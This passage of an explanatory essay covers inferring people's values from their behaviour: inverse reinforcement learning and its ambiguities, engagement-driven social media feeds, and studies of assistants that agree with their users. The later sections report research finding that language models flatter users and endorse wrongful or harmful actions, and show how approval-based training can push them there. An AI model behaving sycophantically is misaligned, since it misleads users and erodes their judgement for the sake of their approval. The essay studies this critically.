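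If β is −1, she tends to pick whatever she values less, so work must be worth 1.39 *less* to her than her friends are. If instead β is 1 but habit or pressure adds 3 to the pull of work without adding to its value, the difference in value plus 3 must equal 1.39. Work is then worth 1.61 less to her than her friends are.

| Assumed planner | β | Added pull of work | Value of work minus value of friends | Predicted share of late evenings |
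|---|---|---|---|---|
| She tends to choose what she values | 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| She tends to choose what she values less | −1 | 0 | −1.39 | 80% |
| Habit or pressure also pulls her | 1 | 3 | −1.61 | 80% |

All three rows fit the data equally well. Watching her for another thousand evenings would make the 80 percent estimate more precise, but it would not help us choose between them. In the first row, she is doing what she wants, and in the other two she is neglecting what she values more.

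We could also watch her in different circumstances. Suppose her friend is sometimes in hospital, and on those evenings she works late only 10 percent of the time. The log-odds fall by 3.58, to −2.20. In the first and third rows, the illness makes seeing her friend worth 3.58 more to her, provided the pull of habit stays the same. So comparing situations can show how much her values *change* without showing where they started. In the second row, the illness makes the visit worth 3.58 less to her. Most of us would dismiss that as absurd, but we would be relying on what we already believe about how people feel about sick friends.

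Suppose also that she works late on only 20 percent of evenings when the senior partner is away. The partner's presence then adds 2.77 to the log-odds. Her choices are consistent with two explanations of this increase. It may be pressure, which we would want to subtract before calculating her values. Or she may want the promotion and see little point in working late if nobody notices, in which case the 2.77 belongs to the value of work.

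Different beliefs can also lead to the same choices. She may long to see her friend but wrongly think that the friend is tired of her. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of ambiguity, in which an agent's behaviour does not fully determine its beliefs about the world or its rewards.

A good fit doesn't show that the planner is right, either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the usual kind of planner can fit any pattern of behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen. It will always produce a reward function, but that function may not describe what the person values if she doesn't choose in the way the planner assumes.

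### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The second row of the table seems far-fetched, and the third needs an extra number. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system could not get the right answer by preferring simple explanations the way scientists do.

They assume the observer knows the person's whole *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so further watching could teach it nothing. They define a planner as something that takes in a reward function and produces a policy. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the person if together they produce her policy, and the observer has to find the compatible pair that describes her correctly.

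Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always output the person's actual policy. With this planner, the lawyer works late whether she loves her work, loves her friends or would rather be a ballet dancer, so her behaviour alone rules out no reward function. This is a problem for anyone who wants to help her. Using an earlier result, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, she might have a reward function under which the helper's loss is at least half of the worst possible.

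A planner that ignores the rewards seems like a poor explanation of behaviour, and a preference for simplicity should help rule it out. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" measures the complexity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. It describes three silly pairs. In the first, the planner ignores the rewards, which are all zero, so the person wants nothing. In the second, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, so she is perfectly rational and wants exactly the life she has. In the third, the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, so she does the worst thing at every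 moment.

None of these silly pairs can be much more complex than the sensible pair, whatever that turns out to be, and they may be much simpler. A program that outputs the sensible pair can run its planner on its rewards to get her policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the silly pairs.

The same trick produces the opposite of the sensible pair if we negate every reward and have the planner reverse the signs before it starts. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by a few characters. An observer that prefers short programs therefore has almost no reason to think that the lawyer values her friends rather than that she values neglecting them and is bad at it.

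The argument holds only for a reasonable programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest possible description, but they would already have to know which pair that is. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not make the inference work either.

This result proves that complete knowledge of behaviour, together with a preference for short descriptions, is not enough to identify a sensible account of what someone values. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the silly ones, so that a preference for simplicity would mislead. They support this by arguing that human biases are intricate and that judgements about them vary. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full description of the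 planner would have to include the size of each effect.

These results are compatible with people having values and with behaviour being evidence of them. Once we fix a planner, we can learn a good deal from the lawyer's 80 percent. The missing assumption could also be short and ordinary. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from watching behaviour.

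### Building in known errors

One response is to give the system a model of human planning that includes the mistakes psychologists have found in real people. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this, using Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences and planning biases together. Bayesian inference starts with several hypotheses and reweights them as evidence comes in.

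One bias in their work is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a benefit's pull falls sharply over a short delay and then more slowly as the delay grows. A standard formula divides the benefit by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per day. Spending an evening finishing a brief would bring the lawyer relief worth 5 that same evening, while spending it at dinner with her friend would bring a benefit worth 10 three days later. When the evening comes, work has a pull of 5 and dinner a pull of 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5, so she works. A week earlier, work has a pull of 5 ÷ 8, or 0.63, and dinner 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91, so she books the table. If she discounted by the same percentage every day, her ranking would not change as the evening approached.

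A system with the usual planner would count each cancelled dinner as more evidence that she prefers work. A system that allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both the booking and the cancellation with one set of values, in which dinner is worth twice as much as the relief. This is an improvement because it uses a pattern that the 80 percent leaves out. But it assumes that the values before discounting are hers and that the discounting is a mistake. Perhaps she enjoys looking forward to dinners but dislikes the dinners themselves. That would also explain the bookings and cancellations, and cancelling would then not be a mistake.

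A system's inferences about what a person values depend heavily on which bias it assumes. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various irrationalities and compared a system that knew the type of irrationality with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption did much more damage than the differences between the irrationalities. In one example, a simulated person can look only a few steps ahead, so she walks to a nearby reward and misses a better one further off. The system that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one, or better. The lawyer would resemble this person if she had never thought past the next promotion round.

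Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from behaviour on many similar tasks. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, summarise the outcome by saying that this is difficult without prior knowledge. We would expect this from the theorem above, because behaviour on more tasks only shows more of the policy, and even the whole policy is not enough to identify the biases.

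The AI researcher Paul Christiano explained why no amount of data removes the difficulty. In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015), he imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would say or do after any sequence of observations. Its task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem, and he thought it was still far from solved.

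Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. But a perfect model of the lawyer would predict that she works late four evenings in five, and a system that acts on that prediction can only imitate her. To do better than she does, the system needs a way to separate her errors from the rest of her behaviour, which predictive accuracy doesn't provide. Christiano writes that this error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He also doubts that there is a principled way to find it by asking what the brain is for. The most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which wouldn't tell us what the lawyer values.

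Christiano accepts that the approach works in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He expects it to succeed for driving and probably to fail for designing a city or running a company. Choosing how to spend one's evenings over a career seems closer to the latter two, because much of the value lies in distant consequences that the person may misjudge.

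### When the planner is slightly wrong

No planner will describe a person perfectly, so it matters how much small errors in the planner distort the inferred values. The main theoretical papers on this, from 2022 to 2024, give different impressions.

Hong and colleagues first prove that, in problems where actions vary continuously, an assumed planner can be very close to the truth everywhere and still lead to a very large error in the inferred values. But their proof uses an artificial kind of person, whose behaviour differs from the assumed planner at exactly the actions in the data.

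They prove that if the behaviour satisfies a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected error is at most proportional to the error in the planner. Roughly, the condition means that as the reward for chocolate rises, someone who already prefers it never switches to vanilla. They know of simple cases that violate the condition, but their results for simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning mostly matched the theorem.

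The researchers also tested ten human volunteers, who landed a spacecraft in a game while the system had to work out from their flying where the landing pad was. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. When the researchers assumed the pilot was an expert, the system misjudged the target. The error shrank steadily as they made the assumed pilot more like the real players.

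This is encouraging for research on human error, but the researchers only had to infer one number, the position of the pad, and they knew the right answer. They also assumed that exactly one set of values fits the data best, so they did not address the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, considered reward functions in general and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions, because two functions can be close by that measure and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. Their own measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when the rankings are opposite. They prove that if the system is wrong by any amount about the discount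 rate, or about how actions lead to outcomes, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5 for any of the standard planners.

A loan illustrates the reason. Suppose a reward function gives the lawyer an extra 1,000 now and takes it back next month with interest. If the interest rate matches her discount rate, the loan makes no difference to what she should do, so her behaviour cannot show whether it is part of her rewards. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Skalse and Abate (2022), includes such loans among the changes to a reward function that preserve the ranking of policies. But if the system has her monthly discount rate wrong by one percentage point, the loan no longer cancels out and leaves a spurious gain or loss of about 10, an error that grows in proportion to the loan, without limit.

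These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a system would give such bad answers. A system that preferred reward functions without huge loans in them might avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidate reward functions, though the true one has to remain among them. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee that a nearly correct planner gives nearly correct values.

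Misjudging the size of β does not change the ranking of the lawyer's values, as we saw when doubling it still left work ranked first. This holds only while β stays positive, because changing its sign reverses the ranking.

Mistakes about a person's options, such as whether the lawyer's friend was in town, also matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that an earlier study by Freedman and colleagues found such mistakes can be catastrophic.

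An error in the assumed pull of habit can reverse the answer even when its effect is predictable. In the lawyer's case, the inferred value of work falls by exactly as much as the assumed pull of habit rises. If the true pull is 3 and the system assumes 2, it infers that work is worth 0.61 less to her than her friends, which is the right order. If it assumes 1, it wrongly infers that work is worth 0.39 more. The answer reverses at 1.39, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure a person's habits accurately enough to be sure which side of that value she is on.

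### People who are still learning

People also choose differently as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

They first consider a person whose average shortfall from the best single option shrinks towards zero over time. If the lawyer learned this way, she might try many arrangements in her first years and eventually settle on the best one. The observer can then identify the best option well enough by assuming it is whatever she did last. But no method can reliably recover how much better it is than the others. An adviser would often need to know that, because the lawyer may have to choose between two arrangements, neither of which is the best.

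An observer can recover more of what a person values if she follows the usual planner and her own estimates of her rewards approach the truth quickly enough. The observer can then work out the relative values of the options from how often she picks each one.

Both results assume that experience eventually corrects her mistakes. That is reasonable for films, which last two hours and can be compared with hundreds of others, but nobody can try hundreds of careers, and the poor man's son in Adam Smith's story recognised his mistake only in old age. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that β is not negative, as almost everyone in the field does, which excludes the second row of our table. An observer who used their method on someone with a settled but mistaken ambition would take the ambition for her values.

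### Words, regret and the body

So far the system has only used evidence of what people do, and the next step is to include what they say. The lawyer says that friendship matters most to her, which seems to favour the third row of the table over the first.

How much her remark favours the third row depends on why people say such things. Suppose we start out thinking the first and third rows equally likely, and that 90 percent of lawyers who value their friends more would say so, while 60 percent of those who value work more would say the same because it sounds better. Her remark then raises the probability of the third row from 50 to 60 percent. If only 10 percent of those who value work more would say they value friends more, the probability rises to 90 percent. The difference comes from our assumption about how honest and self-aware she is.

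Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers speech too, because speaking is behaviour and a complete policy includes how the lawyer would answer any question. Even so, what people say may in practice be the best evidence of their values, and language models get far more of it than of any other kind. But someone still has to assume that the lawyer's words reflect her values better than her other behaviour does.

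Regret looks more promising, because a person who regrets a choice is judging it by some standard of her own. But regret also depends on luck. If the lawyer works late for ten years, she may regret every evening if she is passed over for partner and none of them if she is promoted, even though the evenings were the same. Regret after a promotion would be better evidence of what she values, because it couldn't be disappointment at being passed over.

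Bodily reactions can help distinguish mental states that lead to the same choices. Berridge could tell wanting from liking in his rats only because their lip-licking was a sign of pleasure that did not depend on what they pursued. A wristband could record the lawyer's heart rate during her late evenings, but a fast heart may mean dread or excitement, and we would need other evidence to tell which. Even a perfect measure of pleasure would settle the question of what she values only for a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is all that ultimately matters.

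We could look beyond a person's behaviour to how she reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, whose hand loses only if her opponent Bob holds two particular cards. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. These opposite motives lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

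But this works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" stands for that probability, and variables in the brain have no labels. In real life, we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would usually give us the answer, but they point out that judging other people this way already involves a great many assumptions about them.

### Making the assumptions explicit

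They call these *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which behaviour counts as error or which values a person is likely to have. We cannot infer them from behaviour alone. Two examples are "people usually prefer not to be in pain" and "a person's calm judgement counts for more than what she does under pressure". The first rules out the idea that people generally choose what they value less, because if they did, they would seek out injuries.

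Economists use such assumptions too. The estimate of how much social media use comes from self-control problems depends on treating people's wish to limit their own screen time as evidence of what they really prefer. Researchers who model each platform user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self likewise have to decide which self to serve.

The best reply to Armstrong and Mindermann seems to be to accept such assumptions openly, as they recommend. They hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but nobody has yet produced a short list that works for a whole human life. There is also some reason to doubt that everyone would accept the same list. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which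 people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

A more basic objection is that the approach derives an "ought" from an "is". *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning treats facts about how people behave as instructions for how a machine should behave. Some systems are designed to reduce this problem by staying uncertain about which values a person has and letting her correct them. But the paper argues that being unsure which utility function she has is different from being unsure whether she has one. The lawyer may not place a fixed value on her friendships before anyone asks, in which case a more accurate planner would not reveal one.

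A system can still use the method without settling that question, as long as it treats the assumption as part of the answer. If it takes the lawyer's plans a week ahead as her considered view and the pull she feels at six as interference, it will infer that she values the dinners she keeps cancelling. If it instead goes by how she feels during the evening, and she feels best alone with a difficult brief, it will infer that she is right to cancel. Either conclusion can fit everything she has done, so someone who wants to know whether she is pursuing the wrong thing has to ask which assumption the system used and whether she would accept it.

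## What happens when a system takes choices at face value?

A developer who doesn't want to decide which of people's choices are errors can assume that people want whatever they choose. The system then gives them more of what they click on, keep watching or rate highly. Most social media feeds work roughly like this. People on X write about 400 million posts a day and each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, so the platform has to choose which posts to show. It earns its money from advertising, which gives it a reason to keep people on the site, but "keep people entertained" is too vague to determine which post comes next, so platforms predict reactions they can count. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two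 minutes.

### Two selves and one feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what would go wrong on a platform whose owners cared only about their users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or he may hope somebody takes the bowl away. The host could refill a bowl of salad without this worry.

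In their model, a person has an impulsive self and a long-run self, and she sees items such as videos one at a time. With probability *p*, an item appeals to her impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise her long-run self decides whether to continue. The long-run self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. For every item, she gives up *W*, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* the content's moreishness and *q* its span.

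A session then has two phases. In the first, the long-run self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. In the second, she has had enough but stays until an item fails to hook her impulsive self. That takes *p*/(1 − *p*) further items on average, and she loses *W* on each. Adding the phases gives

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

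average value to her = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The long-run self also decides whether to open the app. It foresees all this and stays away if the average value is negative.

Suppose our lawyer watches short videos on the train home, and *W* is 1. The platform tries three changes to what it shows her.

| Videos | *p* | *q* | *v* | Average number watched | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
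| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Interesting for longer, but worth less each | 0 | 0.89 | 1.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

The platform can measure how many videos she watches but not what they are worth to her. All three changes take her from five videos to nine, so they look equally successful, although only one makes her better off. In the last row, she may be looking for advice on fixing a tap and get a long series of videos when one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value per item.

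If the platform keeps raising *p* from its value in the second row, she watches 14 videos at *p* = 0.9 and gets a value of 1. Slightly above 0.909, the value turns negative and she stops using the app. The platform's figures improve steadily until she leaves. In this example, she watches longest at the level of moreishness where she gets nothing out of it.

Moreishness isn't bad in itself, though, because livelier videos may also be better. If each video's value rises with moreishness, from 3 to 3 + *p*, and *q* stays at 0.8, the value to her peaks at about 11.5 when *p* is about 0.55. At that point she watches slightly more than one unwanted video per trip, but she is still better off than with videos that never hooked her. A platform that tried to eliminate all regretted viewing would miss that gain.

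### Telling the cases apart

Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest several observations that could help a platform find out what sort of content it has. For example, it could survey people after sessions of different lengths. In the model, if *p* is greater than *q*, then beyond some point longer sessions are worth less to the user, and if *q* is greater than *p*, they are worth more. Surveys produce far less data than clicks do, but the platform needs them only to identify the sort of content, and it can then decide how far to rely on the clicks.

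The system could also count how many people open the app. If a change lengthens sessions but fewer people come, the content is probably more like chips, which are hard to stop eating, than salad. Or it could suggest a break. People who are still interested will carry on, while those who simply couldn't stop may leave. Autoplay should have the opposite effect, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

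Each of these inferences depends on an assumption about how a break or autoplay affects people, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption cannot come from data alone. They also openly make a larger assumption by stipulating that the long-run self's preferences are the person's "actual" preferences and that the impulsive self interferes with them.

The model's predictions about behaviour don't depend on that stipulation. The lawyer would watch nine videos, and eventually quit, whichever self's preferences we used to measure her welfare. But the claim that the moreish videos make her worse off does depend on it. In the second row of the table, she watches four videos after her long-run self has had enough, and the model counts each as a loss of 1. If we also counted an impulsive enjoyment of 1.5 for each, the session would be worth 12 to her instead of 6, which is more than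 the 10 she started with. The proposed tests also favour her long-run self, since a survey mostly collects her considered opinion and a break gives her time to form one.

The stipulation seems right for someone who gets off the train annoyed at having watched so much. It is less convincing for a lawyer who plans the rest of her day hour by hour and whose long-run self disapproves of anything unplanned.

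The paper ends with the broader claim that algorithms that learn from human behaviour, whether on platforms or from experts' judgements, inherit people's biases and inconsistencies. It argues that designers should therefore "invert" behaviour, working back to the values and beliefs that produced it. The researchers later developed this as the *inversion problem*, arguing that algorithms should infer people's mental states as well as predict what they will do. For example, correctly predicting the lawyer's ninth video doesn't establish whether she wanted to see it.

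This is close to Christiano's point that a perfect predictor can only imitate the person it predicts. The two-selves model is a planner with a normative assumption built in, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to it. But a video platform can at least ask people whether they agree that the extra viewing was a mistake.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study of Twitter's feed. The 806 participants, all American Twitter users, installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted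 to see tweets like it.

Participants liked the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly better overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. In Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so on politics at least, the ranking matched what people did rather than what they said they wanted.

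The ranked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. They expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about their opponents (−0.17). Readers reported more anger, but also slightly more happiness. Because the ranking was compared with accounts that people had chosen to follow, these differences can't be explained by users simply following angry people.

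Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. They scored roughly 20 tweets for each reader, giving a tweet 1 if she wanted more like it, −1 if she did not and 0 if she was indifferent, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed contained much less of it without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

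So ranking by what people say they want has its own bias, which many users might not endorse if they saw its effect. The simulation also used only 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, and nobody used the new feed for a month to see whether they were glad to have it. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

A newer audit suggests that some kinds of choice are much better evidence of what people value than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and social security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts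 that X's ranking favoured ran slightly against those values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was very slightly positive.

The researchers looked to users' behaviour for an explanation. The posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to hardly matched their values, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). People often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with posts she dislikes may be shown more of them.

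Epstein and colleagues did not test this loop by changing anyone's feed, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people. But if they are right, X could serve users' values better without asking them anything, by relying more on whom they follow and what they share.

### Assistants that agree with their users

An assistant such as ChatGPT can also take people at face value by giving them the answers they approve of. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did.

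The comparison with people uses about 3,000 requests for advice that a columnist or Reddit user had also answered. The human replies endorsed the action in 39 percent of cases. The paper's chart shows each model's difference from that 39 percent, which suggests that the gap is in percentage points and that the models endorsed the action in well over 80 percent of cases. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of statements describing harmful, deceitful or illegal actions.

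HealthDay (2026) reports a case in which someone left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that the park expects visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and regretted the lack of bins. Models seldom tell users outright that they are right. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a man who pretended for two years to his girlfriend that he was unemployed. The model called this unconventional and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

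These percentages leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which left fewer than a third of a typical model's replies to the advice questions. The researchers report the same pattern when they count the excluded replies in various ways, but the size of the gap depends on the method. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are also no longer new. The tests ran from March to August 2025, according to a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

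The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. Compared with those who read criticism, those who read support rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those who read support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who read criticism. Whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

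In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot again made people more convinced they were in the right, by 1.04 points, and less willing to make amends, by 0.49 points, though these effects were smaller. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9 percent higher in quality. They trusted it more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again.

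An important weakness of the live experiment is that it had no neutral chatbot. The researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified, whatever the user had done. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guiltier than they should. The researchers also had no independent finding of who was in the wrong in these conflicts. The experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict can influence people, and that they prefer a favourable one. The two experiments with imagined disputes are better evidence that a verdict can lead people away from a sound judgement, at least if we trust the Reddit users.

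Strangers on Reddit may not be the right comparison, since a friend might be gentler. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* answers a letter on the study and accepts that the right comparison depends on the role an assistant is playing. The researchers chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often treat AI as a neutral outside opinion. That seems a fair test when a lawyer asks whether she was wrong to cancel dinner again, but it would be too strict if she had asked for comfort.

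### How training on approval can produce agreement

Meng's letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". A small calculation shows why a modest preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose a model has two possible replies to the lawyer, one frank and one flattering, and at first gives each half the time. Raters prefer the flattering reply in 60 percent of comparisons. A standard reward model would then score the flattering reply higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

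Developers commonly train the model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of the flattering reply are the original odds multiplied by exp(score difference ÷ penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, that factor is about 58, so the model gives the flattering reply 98 percent of the time. The lawyer will almost never get a frank reply, even though four in ten raters preferred one.

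Real training is more complicated, because a reply has many qualities besides flattery, and developers can tell raters to penalise flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model to test the mechanism, but infer from users' preferences that training has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. They also point out that a developer has little commercial reason to remove a trait that brings people back.

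Unlike the impulsive self in the chips example, the participants weren't rating in a hurry. They answered a survey after the conversation, and many described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or honest. Asking Twitter users what they wanted exposed a problem with counting their reactions, but with assistants, people's answers to such questions can be the source of the problem. Users have also given high ratings to conversations that weaken their own judgement. The developer learns from a rating that the lawyer liked the answer, but she may have liked it because she doesn't yet know what is wrong with it.

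### The case for trusting choices

There is still a good case for relying on people's choices. Choosing usually means giving something up, as the lawyer did with her late evenings, whereas her remark about friendship required no sacrifice. People also like to make themselves look good, which is easier to keep up in survey answers than in how they spend their time and money.

A person also knows things that no observer does, such as how tired she is or which friend has become exhausting to be around. A system that overrides her choices based on a theory of her real wishes may be wrong, and she may never find out that it overrode them. Even when the system is right, treating an adult's decisions as symptoms is somewhat disrespectful. A platform that gives people what they pick at least leaves them in charge.

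Some of the evidence in this section supports taking choices at face value. Twitter's users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, and on X the accounts people follow and the posts they share fit their values quite well. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item, then maximising engagement gives users nearly as much value as they could get. Many ordinary products probably meet those conditions. Even leaving Facebook made people only slightly happier.

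However, what people give up for something is better evidence of what they want when they can see it as they choose. The lawyer spends half an hour on videos a few seconds at a time and never decides whether to spend the full half hour. Following an account, paying for a subscription or deleting an app is more deliberate, and so better evidence of what she wants. The argument for respecting people's choices is also weaker when the platform has selected the options to get a particular response. Kleinberg and his co-authors imagine a host who can engineer each chip to maximise how many the guest eats, and it would be odd for that host to say he was only respecting the guest's decisions. Similarly, someone who returns to a flattering assistant because she thinks it is impartial has chosen impartial advice and is not getting it.

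Someone who defends relying on people's choices can reasonably accept these points and argue that systems should take more of those choices into account. If the lawyer sets her app to stop after five videos and then taps "ignore" on four evenings out of five, both are her choices. Counting taps would favour ignoring the limit, but she set the limit when she was thinking about the whole week.

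## How well do present language models infer what people want?

A language model can draw on more than taps and viewing times. Its training text includes diaries, novels and obituaries, and it can read what the lawyer writes to her friends as well as records of how she spends her evenings. Researchers have started to measure how much a model can infer about what people want, but their studies test different abilities.

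Suppose a model reads the lawyer's calendar and messages. It might predict that she will work late on Thursday, predict that she would rate her satisfaction with life at 6 out of 10, or conclude that working late is a mistake by her own standard. We can check the first prediction by waiting until Thursday and the second by asking her. The conclusion is much harder to check, because we would need to know what she would think if she were well informed and had time to reflect.

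A model could perfectly predict what people will choose without detecting which choices are mistakes. Suppose that 80 out of 100 lawyers work late tonight, and 20 of those 80 would agree on reflection that they should have gone home. A model that correctly predicts who will stay hasn't identified the 20 who made a mistake. Predicting satisfaction wouldn't identify them either, because some of the 20 may be cheerful, and some of the other 60 may be miserable but think that winning a client's case is worth it.

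### What the typical person would choose

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to choose between pairs of invented life stories. Respondents answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each story covers a whole life in a few paragraphs, including work, family, hobbies and the cause of death. The paper gives a sample story, not used in the experiment, in which Mia plays folk music with her brothers, spends much of her touring money on cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

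The team started from 28 basic stories and varied the details at random. The main character could die at any age from 60 to 90, and the household income could be up to a third above or below a typical figure for the job. Some stories also mentioned hardship at work or good health. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble American adults. The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, and told it to answer as an adult American. They ran it before publishing any of the human results, so it could not have learned them from its training text.

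They call their hypothesis the *revelation conjecture*. Its weakest version holds that preferences estimated from the model's choices carry some statistical information about preferences estimated from people's choices. Its strongest version holds that the two estimates differ only by sampling error. The conjecture applies to a particular population and set of choices, and it doesn't require the model to understand anyone.

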